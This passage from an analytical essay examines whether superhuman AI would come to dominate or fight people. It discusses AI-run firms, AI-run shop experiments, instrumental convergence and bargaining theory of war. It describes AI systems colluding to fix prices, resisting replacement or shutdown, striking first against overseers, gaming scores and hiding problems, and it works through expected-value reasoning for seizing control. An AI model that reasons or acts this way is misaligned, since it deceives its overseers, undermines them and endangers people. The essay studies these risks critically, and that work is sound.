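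Christiano agrees with much of their essay. He expects AI systems to have their biggest lead on short, well-defined tasks, and people to stay competitive for longer on big-picture questions. But he thinks people would come to depend on short-term AI that they couldn't check. He compares them to people who know nothing about software supervising the senior engineers building Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good that day. The supervisors could ask the engineers to criticise each other's work and could run short tests, but they couldn't settle a serious argument between two engineers. Christiano says that when people do get good results from experts, it is because they have built trust over a long time.

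Barak replied that an engineer would have to promise something concrete, such as making a website load faster by a given amount. A manager can check that without understanding the code. The engineer couldn't win approval with a story about how rivals would respond, how the company would answer, and so on until the company dominated the market.

Barak's rule would stop many bad projects, but it would also stop any good strategy that showed no measurable gain for years. If such strategies work, only the AI-run firm can use them. If they rarely work, as Barak and Edelman argue, the human-run firm loses very little.

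Measurements can also mislead. A company usually learns more from running an AI system's code than from reading the system's explanation of it, so Christiano expects competition to push companies towards judging by results. But judging by results also rewards a system for making them *look* good, for example by deleting users' complaints. A reader objected that companies would guard against this as they do against shoddy accounting, because they would bear the cost. Christiano agreed that misleading results would probably hurt their profits, but worried that they would retrain the system only until the visible problem went away.

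As Grace noted, employers may avoid an AI system whose goals they can't check. Even a system with the right goals is at a disadvantage, because the employer has to allow for the chance that its goals are wrong.

For example, suppose an airline earns $100 million a year under a human chief executive. An AI system would earn it $110 million a year, but with a 2% annual chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. Its average profit would then be $90 million, so the board should keep the human. If the chance of disaster were 0.5%, the average would be $105 million, and the board should choose the AI system. A board that can't tell which chance is right may reasonably stay with the human. Distrust would matter much less if the AI system could earn $200 million, or if similar systems had run other airlines safely for 20 years.

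### What a fully automated firm could do

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for the AI-run firm, though he is only 25% sure his description is roughly right. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages AIs have because they are software. A firm could make a million copies of its best engineer, each with everything the engineer had learned on the job. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects.

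Patel expects management to change even more. A human chief executive learns about the company mainly from filtered reports and summaries. If the head of Google divided 3,000 working hours a year equally among 200,000 employees, each would get 54 seconds. Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and handling every negotiation. A central copy would absorb what the others learned. He thinks this would also end the problem of employees pursuing their own interests rather than the company's.

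A firm with a human chief executive could have most of these advantages too. The AI engineers in Barak and Edelman's human-run firm are just as easy to copy, and its middle managers could also be AI systems, leaving only the chief executive who can't be copied. Patel thinks it could be worth Google spending $100 billion a year to run an AI chief executive, which could use the computing power to simulate thousands of strategies. But a human chief executive could buy the same simulations and read a summary of the best ten. Neither firm would gain much if the simulated rivals behaved differently from the real ones.

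Grace lists three advantages that an AI system acting on its own might keep over a person who uses AI as a tool:

- There may be no tool that can do the same job.
- The system can make every small choice with the final goal in mind, whereas a tool that does one part of the work doesn't know what the whole is for.
- Using your own abilities is smoother than using a tool. People who are good at mental arithmetic use it all the time, perhaps to buy cheaper groceries, while other people have to get out a calculator.

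The smoothness matters less for a big financial decision, because it is worth taking the time to use a calculator. Grace therefore expects AI systems acting alone to do best where they must deal quickly with people or with a fast-changing strategic situation. Their lead may be small in large, one-off tasks. An AI-run airline might easily win a fare war in which prices change every few minutes, but have little advantage in ordering aircraft.

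Patel does not think one automated firm would necessarily take over the whole economy. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because arranging everything through the market is expensive. If AI makes it cheaper to coordinate work inside a company, companies should grow. But a company also needs an outside measure of whether its plans are working, and profits and losses now provide one. A company that grew too large might no longer know what customers wanted. Patel also expects its shareholders to have more trouble controlling it, because its AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

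### When the person becomes a bottleneck

Barak and Edelman report that in "advanced chess" tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared and programs became much stronger, and they presume the human partner would now be superfluous. The lack of tournaments is weaker evidence than a series of defeats would be, but it is consistent with chess programs now being far stronger than people.

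A simple calculation shows how a useful human partner can become unnecessary. Suppose every decision has two options. A person picks the better one 70% of the time, a program picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The person is right and the program wrong in 14% of decisions (0.7 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 24% (0.3 × 0.8). If the person always knew when to overrule the program, the team would be right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the program alone.

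If the program improves until it is right 99% of the time, the person is right and the program wrong in only 0.7% of decisions, while the reverse happens in 29.7%. Even if the person overruled the program at exactly the right times, the team would be right only 0.7 percentage points more often than the program alone. The person would be right in only about one disagreement in 43, so overruling the program often would make the team much worse than the program.

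People therefore stay useful as long as AI systems make mistakes that people can recognise. In business, they might recognise some mistakes for a long time, because they know things that nobody has written down. An airline's chief executive might know from a private conversation that the transport minister is about to resign, for example. But that advantage disappears if the chief executive tells the AI system, and private knowledge doesn't help if the system's mistakes are too subtle for anyone to notice.

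A person with excellent judgement can also be a bottleneck by being slow. Nobody could approve every fare an airline sets in a day, so the airline can let an AI system set fares within limits and leave aircraft orders to people. It may then find that handing over each further decision raises profits a little.

In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first fully automated companies appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management then spreads quickly, until many companies have a human board, some human workers and almost no human managers. This process is plausible, and it would make Barak and Edelman's two firms hard to tell apart, because an AI system effectively runs any firm whose human chief executive approves whatever it suggests.

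### Shops run by AI

Most of the evidence about real businesses run by AI comes from very small shops. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and talked to customers through the office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

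The shop lost money. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It tried to sell Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that contained free cans. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. It lost the most on metal cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke and which it sold for less than it had paid.

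Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix most of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices in a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss.

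Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, when the shop had taken in $2,649. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two systems sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

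This is a small piece of evidence against Patel's picture of a company managed by copies. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots. Strict procedures helped much more than Cash did as boss. Claudius had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either, which raised its prices and made its delivery promises more realistic. An AI system that handled only clothing and other branded goods also succeeded, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

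Both systems remained easy to fool. An employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Futurism reported that in a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, two AI systems started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

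The customers in these trials were trying to trick the shop, which few ordinary customers do. Anthropic says it would expect a human manager to do better than Claudius did, but it didn't have a person run the same shop for comparison. Because people kept rescuing the business from bad deals, the results don't show how an AI-run firm would do without that help.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with AI systems making all the business decisions. Andon Labs has since opened a shop with a three-year lease and human employees, and a café in Sweden. These are harder to run than vending machines because food goes bad and staff need managing. But a profit in one shop could come from a good location, so a fair test would need many AI-run shops and many similar ones run by people.

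### Simulated vending machines

Simulations can provide many more tests. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep a long task on track by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but the models often performed worse as the simulation went on.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five attempts. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, models start with $500 and write 60 to 100 million tokens during the year, but can see only about 69,000 at a time. By the end of the year, a model can therefore see roughly a thousandth of what it has written and depends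 on its notes for the rest. Patel's central chief executive, which absorbs everything its copies learn, would need a much better memory.

In another version, several models compete, each with its own machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under false names and soon tried to fix prices. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, reported as $11,182, but it isn't clear whether that figure comes from the contest or from the version where each model plays alone. The article on *Vending-Bench 2* gives a human baseline of $63,000, but this seems to be an estimate of what a good player could earn rather than a result anyone achieved.

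Newer models don't always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Claude models, although it behaved more honestly. A human chief executive could help by comparing the models' results and keeping the old one, whereas an AI chief executive that upgraded automatically would have damaged its own business.

Researchers have since built many similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of an online store, a supermarket, a shop that sells abroad, and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It notes that the final balance alone does little to explain why a system succeeded or failed.

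Most of these tests measure whether a system can run a small shop reliably, which takes patience and good records but only ordinary ability. Choosing a strategy against capable rivals is a different task. An airline with perfect accounts can still lose its best routes to a competitor that foresaw a collapse in business travel. The contests between vending machines come closer to testing this, because a low price can take customers from a rival, but the rivals are other AI models and may be easy to beat.

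Allen and McDonald's business-school simulation and O'Neill and colleagues' game of conquest both measured how people performed. But neither had people with AI compete against the same AI working alone, the comparison needed for premise 4. Researchers could make this comparison fairly cheaply by entering three kinds of team in one simulation: people, AI systems, and people advised by those systems. If the advised teams did worse than the AI systems, the people would be overruling good advice or using it too slowly.

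### Corporations

Grace ends her list of counterarguments by saying that the case for AI takeover "proves too much about corporations". An argument proves too much if its reasoning also leads to a conclusion we know is false. She repeats the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, and it is hard to give them exactly the goals people want. One that pursued only revenue might make money for years before it did serious harm. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to destroy humanity or take control of its future. They cause real problems, but people don't usually think of them as a threat to human survival, and many people are glad they exist.

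Grace expects some people to reply that corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI then has to include these differences, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

Patel's essay describes some of the differences. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that they are made of people, who can't be copied. A well-run airline in Dublin can't reproduce its staff in Jakarta, but an AI-run airline could copy its whole management overnight. Corporations run by people also make decisions at human speed, which gives rivals and governments time to respond. Their employees can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign, while an AI-run firm might have nobody who would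 do so.

These are good reasons to expect AI-run firms to be harder to control. But courts, competition authorities, rivals and customers also restrain corporations from outside. Where these restraints were weak, the English East India Company conquered much of India with its own army and governed it until the British government took over in 1858. Having human employees did not prevent this, so outside restraints may matter at least as much as having human employees.

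An AI-run firm would still face those restraints, as long as the people who enforce them could keep up. A competition authority that took a year to study a merger could do little to restrain an airline that could reorganise itself in a day. The authority could use AI to work faster, but its officials would then have to decide how much of the AI's advice to check, just as the human chief executive would.

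## Whether a smarter system must be in conflict with its rivals

Premises 1 to 4 concern what a superhuman AI system could do to its rivals. Those abilities would matter much less if the system had no reason to use them. Premise 5 is that its aims conflict with those of its rivals, and people who worry about AI sometimes write as if greater intelligence were enough to make that true.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to saying that a smarter system must be in conflict with its rivals in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", which proposed that people and machines should merge. His reason, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, was that if two different species want the same thing and only one can have it, in this case dominance, "they are going to have conflict". In a longer passage quoted by AI Impacts, he hoped instead for one team whose members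 all care about each other's well-being.

Altman's conclusion follows from the two species' shared aim, not their intelligence. Two dogs that want the same bone are also in conflict. If one species would rather do mathematics than dominate, the argument doesn't apply, however intelligent either species is. The second species argument therefore also needs a premise about what the second species wants.

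"Conflict" can also mean either opposed aims or a fight. Two airlines that want the last landing slot at a busy airport have opposed aims, but they can settle the matter at an auction. In a fight, such as a war or a price war, both sides spend resources on hurting each other. Opposed aims are common and fights are much rarer, so showing that a smarter system would have aims opposed to its rivals' doesn't show that it would fight them.

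### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. The two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates who used their intelligence to rise in the group and have more children. But they wrote that intelligence by itself doesn't produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else.

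Being clever doesn't require wanting to rule, but an AI system's makers or owners may well give it competitive aims, as the airline's board does. Language models could also pick up such aims from the human writing they learn from, which includes military histories and business memoirs. And a system that doesn't value dominance for its own sake might still seek it as a means to something else.

### Why most aims favour resources

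Money, information and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*, and its best-known advocates are Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

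This could put a system at odds with people who don't object to its goal. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they would probably compete for it. Similarly, an AI system that cares only about punctual flights still has a use for its rivals' landing slots and a reason to stop the board from replacing it.

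Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make this precise by asking what a rational agent would probably do if its final goals were picked at random. A simple case shows why it might keep its options open. Suppose the agent is equally likely to rank three possible outcomes in any order. One choice leads to the first outcome, while another lets the agent pick later between the remaining two. In two-thirds of the possible rankings, the agent's favourite is one of those two, so it will usually make the choice that keeps both open. If that choice kept 99 outcomes open instead of two, 99% of agents with randomly picked goals would make it.

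Tarsney concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Often nobody can tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goal. If an airline's AI system can have either a billion dollars or the trust of every regulator in Europe, the better choice depends on what it wants to do next. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about anything can achieve whatever goal it has.

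Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires. He finds that rationality makes the agent more likely to make some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve its present desires. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow explained why this doesn't settle whether the agent would seek power. An early move that opens up more choices is part of more of the agent's possible plans, so the agent is somewhat more likely to choose it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

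Even Gallow's finding about preserving desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a perfectly rational system might let people correct its aims. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises a person's chance of owning an airline, but it would be odd to predict from this that everyone who wants an airline will buy a ticket.

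The most damaging objection, it seems to me, is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it (Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*).

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The desire for money or power also comes in degrees. Most people want a salary, few will rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Anyone arguing that AI systems would disempower everyone has to show that the systems would want that much power.

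This objection works only if AI systems have other values that restrain them. Thorstad thinks language models already show signs of such values. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gave everyone tumours because that was the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and said its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system will do during a long task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had attacked a company mainly to understand how their test was scored. A system can therefore do harm without hostility towards its victim.

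### What it costs to take control

Even an agent with no scruples has to consider how much effort and resources a plan would take. Taking over the universe would take so much of both that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. Grace gives the example of wanting some good romance, which she says taking over the universe would probably help her get. Taking over would presumably be easier for an AI system, but the argument for danger holds only if it would be so much easier that it becomes the system's best plan. Nobody has shown that it would be.

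As a rough calculation, suppose a system can get a share *u* of what it wants by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize control, it gets everything with probability *s* and otherwise gets nothing, so it does better by trying only if *s* is greater than *u*. A system that schedules operating theatres might get 95% of what it wants by doing its job, so it would need a better than 95% chance of success. A system that wanted to turn the whole galaxy into red cubes would get almost nothing it wants under human rule, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance might be worth taking.

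So Grace's point is a good reason to expect people to be safe from systems with modest aims, but hardly any reason to expect them to be safe from systems with unlimited aims. It also weakens as systems become more capable, because *s* rises. If *s* were 99%, even the scheduling system would gain by trying, unless it cared about something besides schedules.

Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will weigh every option in this way. A system could make forecasts and strategic plans, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Companies have some reason to prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways. But companies also want systems that find new ways to win, and it isn't clear how far they will take this.

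### Why opponents often settle

Even if premise 5 is true, and the system and its rival want the same thing, they may not fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. Whatever the result, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the cost, so a good explanation of war has to include what prevented an agreement.

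Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would cost each side 10. By fighting, A can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and B can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 70. B prefers any settlement that gives it more than 10, which leaves less than 90 for A. Every split that gives A between 70 and 90 is therefore better than war for both countries.

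In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the costs are *c*_A and *c*_B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

The width of this range is *c*_A + *c*_B, the amount the war would have destroyed. A change in A's strength shifts the range without changing its width. If A became cleverer and its chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8, it could demand a larger share, but there would be just as much room for a deal.

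The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Altman's example seems to break the second assumption, since he says only one species can be dominant. Fearon thinks truly indivisible prizes are rare. The sides can often add money or concessions on other issues, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out building contracts. The loser of a draw might refuse to accept the outcome, and Powell (2006) argues that this kind of broken promise is the real cause of wars over indivisible prizes. Dominance may also be easier to divide than it sounds, because it consists of control over many separate things, such as land, power stations and armies.

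### How bargains break down

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may know different things and have reasons to lie about them, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

In the example, suppose B has a secret weapon and believes its chance of winning is 0.5, while A still believes B's chance is 0.2. B now expects 40 from fighting and won't accept less, but A still wants at least 70, so together they want at least 110 out of 100. B could tell A about the weapon, but any country would claim to have one if the claim brought a better deal, so A has no reason to believe it. If B proves the claim by showing A how the weapon works, A can prepare for it.

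Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia wouldn't have believed Japan if it had announced that its forces were good, and explaining Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible war between people and AI systems of roughly human power. Goldstein expects more disagreement than usual about who would win, because nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, the two sides have never fought before, and people may be overconfident because they can't imagine AI systems disobeying them. If an AI system's best weapon were an undiscovered flaw in its opponents'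 software, it also couldn't reveal the flaw to show its strength without letting them fix it.

Trust is harder still when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose A and B now dispute a prize worth 100 a year for two years. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year, but will have a 0.8 chance next year. War costs each side 10, and the winner of a war this year keeps the prize for both years.

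If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A will be able to demand 90 next year, because by then B could expect only 10 from fighting. Even if A lets B have the whole prize this year, B will get only 110 in total, so it attacks.

Both would do better with a lasting deal. If B took 70 each year, it would end up with 140 and A with 60, while A can expect only 50 from a war this year. But A can't bind itself to accept 30 next year, when it will be strong enough to take more. B can see this without thinking A is greedy or dishonest. Fearon points to 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk war partly because they feared Russia would become much stronger.

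An AI system that improves quickly is in A's position, and the people who could still switch it off are in B's. The system might also expect to be switched off and attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are particularly dangerous, because the two sides can keep adjusting a deal if power shifts slowly. An AI system's promises are also weaker because its makers may replace it with a new version that never made them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states and argues that one country might attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence first.

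Some concessions would change who is stronger. If an AI system agrees to have an off switch, it will be weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1939 after the Finns refused to hand over some tiny islands. They refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more.

An advantage in striking first can also rule out a deal. In the original example, suppose A would win with probability 0.95 if it attacked first but only 0.6 if B did. A would then need at least 85 to accept peace and B at least 30, which together exceed the 100 available. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been this large, even in 1914, and thinks it usually just leaves less room for agreement. Software that could disable an opponent's computers within minutes might make such a large advantage more common.

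*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Governments constantly keep secrets from each other, and power is always shifting somewhere, but most disputes end without fighting. However, Fearon's model assumes that both sides will accept a good deal when they see one, and the language models in Payne's simulated crises never made a concession.

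To make deals easier, Goldstein suggests better measurement of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve. In Fearon's model, even the rising side has a reason to accept such limits, since it may avoid an attack by staying weaker.

### When the stronger side can hardly lose

A side can avoid war and still get little from peace. In the first example, B could get at most 30 of the 100. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its cost of fighting falls to 0.1, A won't accept less than 98.9, so B can get at most 1.1. As A's chance approaches 1 and its cost approaches zero, the most B can get also approaches zero.

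Goldstein therefore limits *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to AI systems of roughly human power. He says bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills. A reader of the version posted on a forum made the same point from the ants' side, saying that working out how to negotiate with humans looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem.

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* is more hopeful, arguing that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. This fairly describes most large countries and companies most of the time. But those agents have a reason to be careful because they can all hurt one another. A party too weak to do harm, like ants on a building site, gives the stronger side no such reason. Being ignored also offers little protection to anyone who lives where the stronger side wants to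 build.

The weaker side's best hope may be to raise the stronger side's cost of war, and it can do this without weapons. If A would lose trade worth 15 by going to war with B, A's cost of war in the first example rises from 10 to 25. A will then settle for as little as 55, so B can get up to 45 instead of 30.

### Trade with a weaker party

Under the economic theory of *comparative advantage*, people might still have something to sell to a system that does everything better than they do. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or settle 50 customer complaints in an hour, while a person can write one report or settle five complaints. The system is a hundred times better at reports but only ten times better at complaints.

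In the time the system takes to settle one complaint, it could write two reports. In the time the person takes to settle one, they could write only a fifth of a report. Suppose they trade one report for each complaint. The person can spend an hour settling five complaints and receive five reports, instead of writing one. The system hands over five reports but saves enough time to write ten. The person gains four reports and the system gains five, even though the system is better at both jobs.

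Grace argues in a 2023 essay, *We Don't Trade with Ants*, that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People who expect AI systems to take what they want often cite this lack of trade as if ants had nothing to offer. In Grace's view, ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes, mending small cracks and keeping other insects off crops. People could not force them to do it, and ants would need little in return, but nobody can explain the job to an ant. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the comparison fails on the most important point.

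This is a good reply to the claim that the weak have nothing to sell, but it doesn't show that what they sell will be worth enough to keep them alive. The person in the example needs food, a home and energy. If the system could use the same land and electricity to run computers that wrote 20 reports an hour, it would gain more from them than from the person's work, which saves it at most ten. Farm horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but in rich countries most of them disappeared because their work was no longer worth the land that fed them.

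A person who owned the land could rent it to the system for up to 20 reports an hour and live better than before. Horses didn't have this option because they owned nothing. But property protects its owner only while somebody enforces the law, or while seizing the land would take more resources than renting it. Trade can support peace between an AI system and people while people's work is valuable, but it can't replace the laws that protect them once it isn't.

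### Rivals that cooperate against everyone else

Competing AI systems may also cooperate in ways that harm others. Two airlines can avoid a costly price war by both keeping fares high, but passengers then pay more, which is why competition law forbids firms to agree on prices.

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. Over a very large number of rounds, they learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

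Those programs needed so much practice that a real company might have gone bankrupt before they finished. Language models seem to need much less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached high prices, and that innocent-looking changes to their instructions affected how high those prices were. The models that ran competing vending machines for Andon Labs openly tried to fix prices by email.

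There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

Speed may make this kind of cooperation easier. An airline that secretly undercuts its rival earns extra money only until the rival notices and matches the fare. The temptation to undercut may be large if that takes a month, but there is almost nothing to gain if the rival's software does so within a minute.

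Faster and more capable systems might similarly avoid conflicts worse than price wars. Fearon's leaders fail to agree because they can't prove what they know or bind themselves to a promise, and software might be able to do both. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both players would gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating. Both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and cheats if it isn't. Neither player then gains by submitting a different program.

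Real systems wouldn't be identical, and each would have to make sure the program it had read was the one actually controlling the other system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a more gradual process. An AI system might make a partial commitment early, let the other side verify it, and put off choosing a full strategy until it had learned more. It could also open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other side's commitments.

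The timing matters because a commitment can also be a threat. If one system binds itself to accept no less than 60 out of 100, the other should take 40. But if each does this before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight over a difference they could easily have split.

Clifton and colleagues argue in *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (2022) that greater ability might not be enough to prevent destructive fights between AI systems. Some systems might also value harming a rival for its own sake. And a fight could do little harm to the systems but great harm to people, giving the systems little reason to avoid it. For example, two AI systems whose armies lost only machines might both consider a war a minor loss, even if it destroyed the city they were fighting over.
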